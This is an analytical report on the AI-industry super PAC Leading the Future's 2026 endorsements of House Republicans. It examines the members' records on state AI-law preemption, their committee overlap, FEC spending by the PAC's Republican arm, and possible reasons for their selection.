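The remaining members have little visible record on AI either. Joyce is on the relevant committee and subcommittee, and Haridopolos is on Science. Yakym's main committee writes tax law, Reschenthaler's funds government agencies, and Jack's most relevant seat is on Rules. None of the four Moores is known for work on AI. Any of these members may have put his name to a minor AI bill or questioned a witness at a hearing, but that would hardly make him a champion of AI.

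### The May 2025 roll call

All twelve voted for the House budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium. That is the only recorded vote on preemption they have in common, and it does almost nothing to distinguish them from their colleagues.

Republicans cast 215 votes in favour and two against, with one voting present (House Republican Cloakroom, *Wednesday May 21st 2025*, 2025). Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson voted no, and Andy Harris voted present (Caldwell, *House Passes 'Big, Beautiful' Budget Bill*, 2025). Two more Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and David Schweikert, missed the vote. Nearly 98 percent of the 220 Republicans therefore voted yes. A random draw of twelve of them would include only yes voters about three times in four.

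The bill also covered far more than AI. It extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts and paid for border security, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium would have had to oppose the president's main legislation to register that objection. Bloomberg Government's *Vulnerable House Members Arm Midterm Rivals With Trump Bill Votes* (2025) described the three who withheld support as fiscal hardliners, so we can't infer views on AI even from their votes.

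At least one yes vote came from an opponent of the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote on X in June 2025 that she had not known the provision was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The Senate's 99–1 vote is a somewhat better guide to opinion because it was on the moratorium alone, but none of the twelve voted in it.

### Bills, letters and pledges

Members choose which bills to sponsor and which letters to sign, so these choices are better evidence of their views than a party-line vote. This evidence does not support the idea that Leading the Future simply picked the House's most committed supporters of preemption.

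H.R. 5388 is the clearest case. It had no cosponsors, and Leading the Future did not add the bill's author, Baumgartner, until the second round.

Two other Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the administration on 19 February, according to The Ripon Advance's *Evans urges administration to develop national AI approach*. Their letter, published by Evans's office, listed state laws they considered burdensome and asked the Commerce Department to include them in the report Trump had ordered. They counted 145 AI-related state laws enacted in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before. Both men sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither is in the first round.

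The list also omits the five signatories of the March pledge: Speaker Mike Johnson, Steve Scalise, Brett Guthrie, Jim Jordan and Brian Babin. Including Baumgartner, Evans and Langworthy, at least eight Republicans outside the list had publicly backed a national framework or attacked state AI laws before 16 April. Of the members on the list, McCormick had clearly done so, and Obernolte was known to be preparing a bill.

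Letters on the other side are less useful. A November 2025 letter from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) opposed both a moratorium and Trump's planned executive order, and praised California's safety law for the largest AI companies. But Matsui is a Democrat, so a Republican's absence from her effort is weak evidence of his views.

None of the other eleven was an original cosponsor of Obernolte's later bills, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, though any of them could have joined him. The Republicans who joined both were Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and neither is in the first round. The American Leadership in AI Act had one Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026*. The Republican was presumably Obernolte, since Lieu led the bill.

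This could have an innocent explanation, since members often wait for a bill to reach committee before supporting it, and some may have thought Obernolte's bills too strict on developers. Still, by July the "champions" had not, as a group, backed the best-known House effort at a national framework.

### How unusual is the group?

Four of the twelve members on the list, or 33 percent, sit on Energy and Commerce. The committee has 30 Republicans, about 14 percent of the 220 in the House at the time of the budget vote, so the list has about 2.4 times as many Energy and Commerce members as a proportional list would.

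A random draw of twelve Republicans would include 12 × 30/220, or about 1.6, committee members on average. The chance of drawing exactly *k* committee members is C(30, *k*) × C(190, 12 − *k*) / C(220, 12), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* people from *n*. Summing this for four or more gives about 6 percent. That is suggestive, but the evidence would be much weaker with one fewer committee member, because a random draw would include three or more about 21 percent of the time.

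The same method works for other committees and for leadership posts:

| Group | House Republicans in it | Members of the twelve in it | Chance of at least that many in a random dozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce | 30 (14%) | 4 (33%) | 6% |
| Energy and Commerce, Science or Judiciary | 71 (32%) | At least 7 (58%) | 5% |
| Speaker, majority leader and whip | 3 (1%) | 1 (8%) | 16% |
| Those three, the chief deputy whip and the Republican Study Committee chairman | 5 (2%) | 3 (25%) | 0.1% |
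| Those five and the chairmen of the 20 standing committees | 25 (11%) | 3 (25%) | 14% |

The House had a few vacancies and special elections between May 2025 and April 2026, but changing the total by two or three members would barely affect these figures.

The leadership rows show how easily such a calculation can mislead. When only five posts are counted, a random dozen members would include at least as many of their holders as the list does about once in 850 draws. But two of those posts are counted only because members of the list hold them. The result becomes unremarkable once the count includes the 20 committee chairmen, who have at least as much influence over legislation as the head of a caucus and none of whom is on the list.

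This objection applies less to the committee figures, because Energy and Commerce was an obvious place to look before anyone saw the names. It still applies to some extent, because the result might depend on which subcommittee is checked. The May 2025 AI hearing took place in a different subcommittee from Communications and Technology, where all four of the list's Energy and Commerce members sit. Communications and Technology has 17 Republicans, and a random dozen would include four of them less than 1 percent of the time, which seems much stronger evidence than the 6 percent figure.

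These percentages measure how often a similar pattern would appear if the twelve were chosen at random, not the probability that Leading the Future chose members because of their posts. A list of twelve names can't separate one reason for choosing a member from another that goes with it. Energy and Commerce also handles health care, energy and telecommunications, and many industries court its members, so a group that wanted well-connected Republicans for reasons unrelated to AI could have ended up with the same four.

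However, eight of the twelve members are not on Energy and Commerce, at least eight hold none of the leadership posts in the table, and most had no public record of fighting state AI laws. Leading the Future therefore can't have required a seat on the committee, a leadership post or such a record for a place on the list.

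## Checking whether money followed the endorsement

American Mission, the network's super PAC for Republicans, advertised for at least two of the twelve members, John Joyce and Guy Reschenthaler. Both ad campaigns ran during the general election, months after the list came out. For most of the other members, there is little evidence from after early July, so the final spending on each could be anywhere from zero to a few hundred thousand dollars. FEC records can show the amount for each member.

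### How to read the filings

1. Look up American Mission on the FEC's website by its committee number, C00916692, rather than Leading the Future's, C00916114. For Republicans, check Building the Future (C00960328) as well.
2. Open the committee's independent expenditure reports and find every entry that names the candidate.
3. Add up the amounts of the individual entries, and leave out the running totals printed beside them.
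4. Sort the entries by election: primary, runoff or general.

Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma congressman who ran for the Senate, was not on the April list but makes a good example. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, has two entries for him. One covers media placement and text messages, the other media placement and production:

$101,980.44 + $118,636.11 = $220,616.55

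The form lists that same total beside each of the two entries as the year-to-date figure, so adding up the column would give $441,233.10, twice the real amount. The total at the foot of the report, $550,701.24, is also too high because it includes $330,084.69 for Barry Moore's Senate runoff in Alabama.

The running total can reveal missing reports. Another *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 26 July, lists a single new payment of $276,802.78 for Harriet Hageman of Wyoming but a year-to-date total of $333,254.41. The other $56,451.63 must be in an earlier report. The running total restarts for each election, so a candidate's full sum is the last total for the primary plus the last totals for any runoff and the general election.

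The form has tick boxes for primary or general election and for support or opposition. Converting the form to plain text can lose the ticks, so it helps to check the original page. Hern's June entries were presumably for his primary. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists a further $252,901, dated 2 July, for the general election, which brings American Mission's spending on him to at least $473,500.

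Identical entries can also be misleading. Transformer's log of filings lists two payments of $555,568 by Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, on 13 February to support Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois. These could be two purchases or one purchase reported twice. Each entry in a filing has its own transaction number, which helps to determine which it was. Citation Needed's total of $1.4 million for Jackson matches the log only if both payments count.

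### What the twelve received

Transformer's log runs to 31 March 2026, about two weeks before the announcement, and contains no payment for any of the twelve. Up to that date, zero is a safe figure for all of them. After it, the answer depends on the member:

| Member | American Mission's spending | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| John Joyce | $240,451, general election | Nothing significant |
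| Guy Reschenthaler | Part of $351,056 spent jointly with a crypto super PAC, general election | American Mission's share |
| Tom Emmer | None by 9 July | The rest of the campaign |
| Rich McCormick | None by 9 July | The rest of the campaign |
| Brian Jack | None by 9 July | The rest of the campaign |
| Jay Obernolte | None by 31 March or from 12 June to 2 July | His June primary; July onwards |
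| Russell Fry | None by 31 March or from 12 June to 2 July | April to early June; July onwards |
| Brandon Gill | None by 31 March or from 12 June to 2 July | April to early June; July onwards |
| August Pfluger | None by 31 March or from 12 June to 2 July | April to early June; July onwards |
| Rudy Yakym | None by 31 March or from 12 June to 2 July | April to early June; July onwards |
| Mike Haridopolos | None by 31 March or from 12 June to 2 July | April to early June; July onwards |
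| Moore | $330,084.69 if he is Barry Moore; otherwise none by 31 March or from 12 June to 2 July | Which Moore; July onwards |

Joyce's case shows why the source of the money needs checking. On election night, White's *Election results* listed Joyce's district among the races with super PAC money. The tracker behind that page, Tech Influence Watch (formerly Follow the Crypto), covers the crypto industry as well as AI, so a race can appear there without any AI money. In Joyce's race, though, Citation Needed's post-election figures for Pennsylvania attribute the whole $240,451 to American Mission.

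Reschenthaler's figure is less clear. Citation Needed gives a combined total of $351,056 for American Mission and Defend American Jobs, the Republican arm of the crypto network Fairshake, so American Mission may have paid most of it or very little. By early November, the two committees had both spent in 15 races and had supported the same candidate in each, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*.

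In June, Citation Needed's page on Reschenthaler's race showed no spending by either industry's super PACs, but a zero recorded for him then would have been out of date by November. That is a reason to treat the mid-year zeros for Emmer, McCormick and Jack as provisional. On 9 July, Citation Needed's *Minnesota* showed no AI super PAC active in Emmer's state, and its *Georgia* showed AI super PACs in four House districts, none of them McCormick's or Jack's.

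The evidence for the remaining members has gaps. *Recent expenditures* lists payments from 12 June to 2 July, and none of the twelve appears, but according to the page, recent spending may be missing because of filing schedules. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his June primary, which fell between the end of Transformer's log and the start of that list, so he is the most likely of the group to have had an advertising campaign that neither source would show. The lack of a tracker page for a member isn't evidence that no money was spent to support them.

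However, the network's super PACs can't have spent more than $985,500 on any of the twelve. That is what they spent on the New York Democrat Joseph Morelle, who is eighth in Citation Needed's ranking of candidates by the network's spending, and none of the twelve is in the top eight.

In July, Citation Needed listed $330,084 in American Mission spending on Barry Moore's Senate race. The June filing shows the same total, all labeled as runoff money. If he is the Moore on the list, he is the third member to have received support, but it would be odd to count spending on a Senate campaign as help for a House incumbent.

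Members can also receive money directly from the AI industry, within legal contribution limits. By 9 July, AI companies or their executives, including Andreessen Horowitz, had given $176,500 to support Emmer, about three-quarters of what they had given to all candidates in Minnesota. A June page from Citation Needed that also counts crypto donors puts Emmer's total at $1,163,487, out of $8.31 million he had raised. Most of the difference is presumably crypto money. These gifts are separate from the endorsement, so a member with a zero in American Mission's filings may still have received money from the industry. Jack's corresponding figure was $11,500.

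### The Republicans who got large campaigns

By the end of March, American Mission had spent about $3.16 million on six Republicans, none of them a sitting member of the House. It spent the most on Chris Gober, a lawyer running in Texas. Media trackers can give a much lower figure than the filings for the same campaign. The Texas Tribune (2026) cited an AdImpact estimate of about $372,000 for airing American Mission's pro-Gober advert, while the entries in Transformer's log add up to twice that. The filings also cover production, text messages and other costs, so comparisons between candidates should use only one kind of figure.

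The table compares Joyce with the main Republican beneficiaries. The figures to 31 March come from Transformer's log, and the later ones come from Citation Needed's pages, except for Aaron Flint's, which comes from News Times. Its article *I got crushed* (2026) reported $877,000 in adverts for Al Olszewski's opponent in a Montana primary, evidently Flint, whom Leading the Future had promised to support.

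| Candidate | Contest | American Mission's spending | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | South Carolina, Senate | About $2.7 million | Late 2026 |
| Julia Letlow | Louisiana, Senate | $1.2 million | Late 2026 |
| Jim Kingston | Georgia 1 | $960,428 | 9 July |
| Aaron Flint | Montana 1 | $877,000 | June |
| Chris Gober | Texas 10 | $747,550 | 31 March |
| Clay Fuller | Georgia 14 | $686,579 | 9 July |
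| Thomas Feely | Arizona 1 | $616,448 | 2 July |
| Tom Sell | Texas 19 | $578,986 | 31 March |
| Jessica Steinmann | Texas 8 | $511,025 | 31 March |
| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina 1 | $509,067 | 31 March |
| Houston Gaines | Georgia 10 | $261,555 | 9 July |
| **John Joyce** | Pennsylvania 13 | $240,451 | After the election |
| Jace Yarbrough | Texas 32 | $129,367 | 31 March |

Citation Needed reports that American Mission and Building the Future together spent $5.2 million supporting Graham. Building the Future spent about $2.5 million in total, all on one Senate candidate, which leaves about $2.7 million from American Mission for her. By the middle of the year, Citation Needed had counted $1,194,965 from American Mission for her, so more than half of its spending on her came later. American Mission had also spent $374,286 on Lindsey Graham's candidacy for the same seat.

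Joyce received a quarter of what Kingston did. Four sitting House Republicans got more than Joyce, and all were running for the Senate: Letlow, Hern, Hageman and Barry Moore.

Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million in total for Kingston, Flint and Chris McGowan in its announcement to Fox News. It exceeded that pledge, with about $1.84 million going to Kingston and Flint alone.

The candidates in the table, plus Hern, Hageman, Barry Moore and Lindsey Graham, account for about $11.5 million of the $16.3 million that American Mission spent. Most of these figures cover only part of the year, so the true amount can only be higher. That leaves at most about $4.8 million for Reschenthaler, the rest of the first round, McGowan and every other Republican the committee supported. Even if the committee had spent all of it on the eleven first-round incumbents other than Joyce, the average would be about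 $435,000 each, less than half of Kingston's total.

### Spending by party

The network's three super PACs that buy adverts spent about $37.6 million on 50 races. Citation Needed breaks it down like this:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

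The network therefore split its money evenly between Republican and Democratic races. It spent nearly all, and perhaps all, of the $8.2 million in attack money opposing Alex Bores. In other races, it spent its money supporting candidates.

Joyce's $240,451 was about 1.3 percent of the Republican total. Adding all of Reschenthaler's joint figure, including the crypto money, would bring the two members' share to just over 3 percent.

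Totals for "AI super PACs" include Leading the Future's rivals. *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* reports that AI super PACs had spent $35.7 million for Democrats and $25.5 million for Republicans by early November. A reader who took those figures for Leading the Future's would wrongly think it favoured Democrats. Totals for a single candidate can mislead in the same way. In July, Citation Needed put support for Hern at $1,281,858, but groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation were paying for adverts for him. That sum combines American Mission's money with money from Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of the rival network Public First.

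### What the filings leave out

The filings may show little about who made an advert. In American Mission's June report, all four payments for Hern and Moore went to one company, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, at a mailbox address in Reno, Nevada. They covered production, text messages and buying advertising space, work that several firms would often do. The July payment for Hageman, which was for buying advertising space, went to the same company.

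Campaign Legal Center (2026) challenged this kind of reporting in its May complaint. It argues that committees must disclose the recipients of their spending, and that naming a company set up to pass the money on does not meet that duty. According to *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, neither of the companies that American Mission and Think Big paid appears to be "a bona fide commercial vendor operating at arm's length".

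That last allegation matters most. A super PAC can hire a media firm that hires others, so reporting a single payee does not prove wrongdoing. American Mission has an ordinary defence if the company does real work and sets its own prices. But if the company exists only as an intermediary between the super PAC and the firms that do the work, the public has lost the information the disclosure rules are meant to provide. The complaint remains an allegation, not a finding by the FEC. American Mission was still reporting payments to a single company in late July, more than two months after the complaint.

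Even if every allegation in the complaint is true, someone checking the April list could still see from the entries that American Mission spent $240,451 to support Joyce. The entries would not show which firms produced his adverts, how much went on airtime, or how much the intermediary kept. Those details would help establish whether the network shared vendors with a member's own campaign, which is one way illegal coordination can happen.

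The nonprofit Build American AI is a bigger obstacle to confirming that no money was spent on a member, because it runs issue adverts and doesn't disclose its donors. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave to it as well as to the two party super PACs, but this doesn't show who else funded it or which members benefited. A full search of the FEC's records could prove that American Mission bought no adverts for Yakym, for example, without showing whether the nonprofit had helped him.

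### What the adverts were about

Zac Moffatt's statement about the twelve was almost entirely about AI, but the network's adverts in the early primaries mostly were not. Particle News' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*, which covers the contests in Texas, North Carolina, New York and Illinois, found that both Leading the Future and Public First largely left AI out of their adverts and talked about immigration, Donald Trump and health care instead. Particle News is an aggregator, so this evidence is second-hand, and it covers the early contests rather than the general election campaigns for Joyce and Reschenthaler.

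The filings do not show whether an advert for Joyce mentioned AI, because they describe payments in terms such as "media placement" and do not include the script. Checking this requires the advert itself. Citation Needed collects such adverts but says on its race pages that it finds them mostly by hand and may have missed some.

The committees' names don't help viewers either. The Texas Tribune noted that the AI groups active in Texas, on both sides, had generic names that obscured their ties to the industry. Its examples were Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. "American Mission" is no more informative, so a voter could read the sponsor's name on one of its adverts and still not know that AI investors had paid for it.

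Leaving AI out of the adverts makes sense for winning a primary, since Republican voters may care much more about immigration than about which level of government regulates AI. But it limits what the group can claim from the result. Flint beat Olszewski by 30 points after the $877,000 in adverts, and Olszewski told News Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with that kind of money. Flint also had Trump's endorsement. If the adverts for him followed the usual pattern, his voters were choosing a Trump-backed Republican, and few of them probably voted for him to show support for overriding state AI laws.

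## Testing explanations of why these Republicans were chosen

Leading the Future has never published its selection criteria, and neither the members' records nor the later spending points to a single rule behind the April list. The group's endorsements of many other politicians in 2026 help narrow down the possibilities, because an explanation that fits the twelve but nobody else the group supported is probably wrong.

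### The other endorsement lists

On 22 May, five weeks after the first round, the group named ten more House Republicans:

| Member | State | Main post or committee |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Scalise | Louisiana | House majority leader |
| Brett Guthrie | Kentucky | Chairman, Energy and Commerce |
| French Hill | Arkansas | Chairman, Financial Services |
| Richard Hudson | North Carolina | Chairman of the party's House campaign committee; Energy and Commerce |
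| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma | Chairman, Republican Policy Committee |
| Julie Fedorchak | North Dakota | Energy and Commerce |
| Michael Baumgartner | Washington | Judiciary; author of H.R. 5388 |
| Lance Gooden | Texas | Judiciary |
| Andy Barr | Kentucky | Financial Services |
| Julia Letlow | Louisiana | Appropriations |

The party posts of Hudson and Hern appear in a release from the campaign committee itself (NRCC, 2026) and in The McCarville Report's *Hern Launches Campaign for U.S. Senate Seat in Oklahoma*.

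These ten are much more powerful than the first twelve. Five of them are either among the eight leaders House Republicans elect, who include the heads of the policy and campaign committees, or among the 20 other members who chair standing committees. Ten random picks from the 220 House Republicans would include five or more of these 28 people only about 0.4 percent of the time. Among the first twelve, only Emmer certainly holds such a post, though Blake Moore may too. Twelve random picks would usually include one or two.

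The members named in the second round, in May, also have a stronger record on preemption. Scalise and Guthrie had signed the March statement promising to act on the White House's recommendations, and Baumgartner had written the bill to stop states enforcing AI rules. On its own, the May list would have left few people wondering what its members had in common. But Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, who had asked the administration to target burdensome state laws, are on neither list.

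Barr, Hern and Letlow were running for the Senate, and American Mission spent money on all three. In the same month, WFMD carried a Fox News report that the group would spend $2 million on Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, $1.5 million of it immediately. So Hern and Letlow, at least, had a public promise of spending at about the time they were endorsed, unlike the twelve Republicans on the April list.

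The second Republican announcement put more emphasis on jobs and China than the first. Vlasto had already mentioned both subjects when he endorsed three Democrats in May, so this looks more like a change in message than a change in how the group chooses members.

Leading the Future had probably already named five other Democrats before those three endorsements. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules, lists eight, all sitting House members, on a page mocking them: Sam Liccardo and Jimmy Gomez of California, Josh Gottheimer and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, Yvette Clarke and Ritchie Torres of New York, and Val Hoyle of Oregon. Leading the Future endorsed more Democratic incumbents in September.

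The group evidently doesn't require the politicians it supports to oppose AI regulation in general. Democrats Hoyle, Menendez and Torres had all said that AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios. A politician can believe that and still want the rules to come from Congress.

A week after the April list, the group also endorsed 18 Republicans in state legislative races, named in The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026). They came from eight states and included two speakers, Daniel Perez of Florida and Matt Hall of Michigan. The group said it would endorse Democrats later. Although it wants to override state AI laws, the group has reason to cultivate the legislators who write them, because they decide what AI companies must do until Congress acts.

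### Access to party leaders

If the group mainly wanted access, it would endorse people in both parties who control the agenda and would care less about their views on AI. This fits well with the second round, the two state speakers and several of the Democrats. It also fits Emmer and Reschenthaler, who count votes for the House majority. Endorsing Democrats would make sense, since the House could change hands in November.

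Researchers disagree about whether such money buys access or goes to candidates who already agree with the donors. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "will probably listen" to an industry that spends heavily on elections, and that they may fear angering it. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the AI groups were backing candidates who already shared their views. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. Both were talking mainly about candidates who received money, and Roberts was talking about newcomers. An incumbent in a safe seat who gets only a press release has less reason to feel grateful to the super PAC or to fear it.

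The first round fits the explanation poorly. Yakym, Gill and Haridopolos control little of the House's agenda. Neither Speaker Mike Johnson nor Tom Cole, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, is on either list. Leading the Future also named a first-term member before the majority leader, which it would hardly have done if it cared only about power.

The order might have a mundane cause, such as some members taking longer to agree than others. Evidence about whom the group approached, and who declined, would help a lot to settle the question. If Johnson and Scalise were among the first it asked, the access explanation becomes much more convincing. If it never asked Johnson, it probably wasn't working down a list of the most powerful Republicans.

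### Influence over the committees that write AI law

A group trying to shape legislation would favour members of Energy and Commerce, followed by Judiciary and Science. A third of the twelve members in the first round sit on Energy and Commerce, but that pattern was found by studying those same names, so the second round is a fairer test. Three of the ten members in that round, Guthrie, Hudson and Fedorchak, sit on the committee. Ten House Republicans drawn at random would include at least three committee members about 14 percent of the time, so the result supports the explanation only slightly.

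Such a calculation treats Guthrie as an ordinary member, although he counts for more because he chairs the committee. The state list also supports the explanation. Justin Wilmeth has chaired the Arizona House's committee on AI, Tracy Pennycuick the Pennsylvania Senate's technology committee, and John Albers a Georgia Senate study committee on AI.

But both House rounds omit Jim Jordan and Brian Babin, who chair the Judiciary and Science committees, even though they had signed the same March statement as Guthrie. Both rounds also omit Evans and Langworthy, who sit on Energy and Commerce and whom we would expect to see if this explanation were right.

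Changes in committee membership would be a better test. If members leave Energy and Commerce in the next Congress and the group stops supporting them and backs their replacements, then committee seats matter to its choices. If it continues to support the same members regardless of their committees, it chose them for another reason.

### Closeness to Trump

Moffatt tied the twelve to the Trump administration's "vision", and some of them have strong links to the president. Brian Jack was Trump's White House political director. Russell Fry won his seat in 2022 with Trump's endorsement by beating Tom Rice, a Republican who had voted to impeach Trump. Emmer fits this explanation poorly, since Trump helped defeat his bid for Speaker in 2023.

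This explanation is hard to test against the list because nearly every House Republican now supports Trump, so a list chosen for any other reason would look loyal as well. The group's choices in open races are more informative because it had alternatives. Trump had endorsed Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa when the group backed them, but had not yet endorsed anyone in the Georgia race, where it backed Jim Kingston, according to Fox News. All three Senate candidates in its May spending plan had Trump's support. The group therefore doesn't wait for Trump's endorsement before backing a candidate, but it seems reluctant to oppose anyone he has endorsed.

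Its adverts suggest that the loyalty is partly for show. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded both American Mission, which praised Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior", and Think Big, which told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA".

The White House had already objected to this two-party approach. In October 2025, NBC News' *'Slap in the face'* reported that officials were angry that Leading the Future had launched without consulting them, that it planned to support Democrats, and that one of its leaders, Vlasto, was a former aide to Chuck Schumer. One official said that no group "run by Schumer acolytes" would have the president's blessing and that donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

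The officials were anonymous, so the report is good evidence of irritation among Trump's staff but weaker evidence of what Trump himself intended. The White House and the group disagreed little about policy. Fortune (2025) had described the group at its launch as aligned with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. The quarrel was about helping Democrats, who needed only three more seats to win the House.

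At the end of March 2026, Innovation Council Action, a more loyal alternative run by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, announced that it had $100 million. Sacks welcomed it. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported that people saw it as a solution to the White House's problem with Leading the Future. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* said the new group would support deregulation and oppose candidates who wanted stricter rules.

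Leading the Future published its list about two weeks later, in a conservative outlet, with a statement praising the administration. The list could have been a peace offering, especially as the new group might have competed for the same donors. The timing fits, but nobody at either group has confirmed this, and a super PAC would want to court Republicans before the summer primaries anyway. If the list was a peace offering, it was a small concession, because Leading the Future went on endorsing Democrats in May and September.

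The rival also became less of a threat. By June, Transformer could find no election spending by Innovation Council Action. One of the nonprofit's officers had filed to dissolve it on 29 April and reversed the filing 11 minutes later. A spokesperson said earlier reports of its spending plans were still accurate.

The best practical test of this explanation is whether the group would back a Republican against Trump's own candidate. It did not clearly do so in any of its known 2026 choices. Messages between the White House and Moffatt about the April names would be better evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to see them.

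### Safe seats and a high win rate

A super PAC that wants a reputation for winning can endorse people who were going to win anyway. Moffatt told Fox News in April that "recent success across other primaries" had let the group expand. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, expected whichever AI network won to use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR story.

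The twelve come from districts that Republicans usually win comfortably, as this explanation predicts, but so do most House Republicans. Even if one in ten had faced a close general election, a random selection of twelve would have included nobody from a close race more than a quarter of the time. The list's makeup therefore can't show that the group sought easy wins.

Leading the Future's general-election spending is better evidence. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and that Leading the Future had spent modestly, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, thought the industry had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. On that view, the super PAC picked safe seats partly to avoid giving opponents an issue.

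The two AI networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly in races whose outcome was uncertain, and $21.3 million of it went into the contest over Alex Bores. A group concerned above all with its win rate would have avoided that race. The wish to win cheaply may therefore explain the lists of incumbents, which need no spending, but not the group's biggest campaigns.

A press release that counted safe incumbents among the group's victories would support this explanation, as would an internal plan that ranked members by their chance of winning.

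### Reward for members already in touch with the industry

This explanation is the closest to the group's own words, because the announcement described the members as people who had "engaged with the industry". If it is right, each of the twelve should have a history of meetings, events or donations before April. Obernolte's work on the AI task force fits, and so does McCormick's defence of the state moratorium at an industry event. AI companies and their executives also gave heavily to Emmer.

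However, donations don't distinguish the chosen Republicans from the rest. Tom Cole is on neither list, but Oracle, Anduril and Palantir or their executives gave him about $58,000, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. That is about five times what Jack had received from the whole industry by July.

A bigger problem is that contact with the industry is so common. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, Michigan Public reported, so it would be hard to find a member on a relevant committee whom none of them had approached. Federal lobbying reports don't show which members had the most contact, because they name only the chamber that lobbyists contacted. Members' calendars would help, but few members publish them.

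Andreessen Horowitz also invests heavily in cryptocurrency, so some of these relationships may have begun through crypto. Emmer has long supported the industry, and Hill and Barr sit on the committee that handles much of its legislation. That could explain why an AI group endorsed members who had said little about AI. If so, Gill and Yakym might have crypto connections that predate any interest in AI.

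Access best explains the group's lists as a whole, though it fits the first round worst. The most plausible account of April is that the group collected friendly incumbents who were likely to return to Congress, named those who were ready, and then added more powerful members in May. That would produce a list with some obvious choices, such as Obernolte and Emmer, and several that no single criterion explains.

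### Why Republicans' support is worth having

Preemption divides Republicans, so even an inexpensive endorsement can be useful. Trump, Sacks, Scalise, Baumgartner and Senator Ted Cruz want a national standard and regard state laws as a burden on American companies competing with China. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that a White House adviser named Baasch was pushing preemption on Capitol Hill as Sacks and another AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, moved on.

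The Republicans opposing them have different objections. Governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas defend the states' right to legislate. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wants rules that protect consumers from AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to the moratorium after voting for the bill that contained it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and public support. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described the danger this opposition posed to the president's agenda as early as that November.

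Some Republicans don't belong clearly to either side, because a member can want a federal standard and still reject the version Leading the Future prefers. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the fight against the moratorium, then drafted a bill to write Trump's national framework into law. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), Public First's nonprofit ran an advert supporting that bill and her children's online safety bill.

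The dispute played out in Utah, where state Republicans tried to require developers to disclose the risks of new AI models and the White House blocked the attempt. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican in the House, acted as a broker between the two, according to Deseret News (2026). Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from the state who co-founded Public First, said he was disappointed by the White House's intervention. He was more positive about later executive actions asking for early federal access to test new models.

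In Florida, the group has put $5 million into the dispute, directing it towards Representative Byron Donalds' campaign to succeed DeSantis, who could not run again. Supporting Donalds did not require the group to attack DeSantis.

A House Republican who votes for preemption can face criticism from a governor, a state legislature and conservative activists at once. Because the Republican majority is slim, a handful of nervous members could stop a party-line bill. By endorsing those members publicly, a well-funded group shows that it approves of their position and might help if they get into trouble. Carson offered the same reassurance to the other side, saying in a release quoted by Axios that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

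Republican voters are probably less of a danger to such a member than the general public is. A Fox News poll in the WFMD story found that 56 percent of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 63 percent thought it hurt privacy, but a majority of Republicans supported AI. That support may be another reason for announcing the names in Breitbart. Some risk remains, because many Republicans dislike technology companies whatever they think of AI.

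Even if Republicans were united, a federal AI law would almost certainly need Democratic votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This is the best practical defence of supporting both parties, the approach that annoyed the White House, since a group that supported only Republicans might please Trump and still fail to get its law.

### The Republicans that Public First supported

Public First's Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC, is a useful comparison because it also had to choose Republicans with AI in mind. Stewart runs it, and much of its money comes from the nonprofit Public First Action. Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by November, according to Koltai. In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative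 AI project*).

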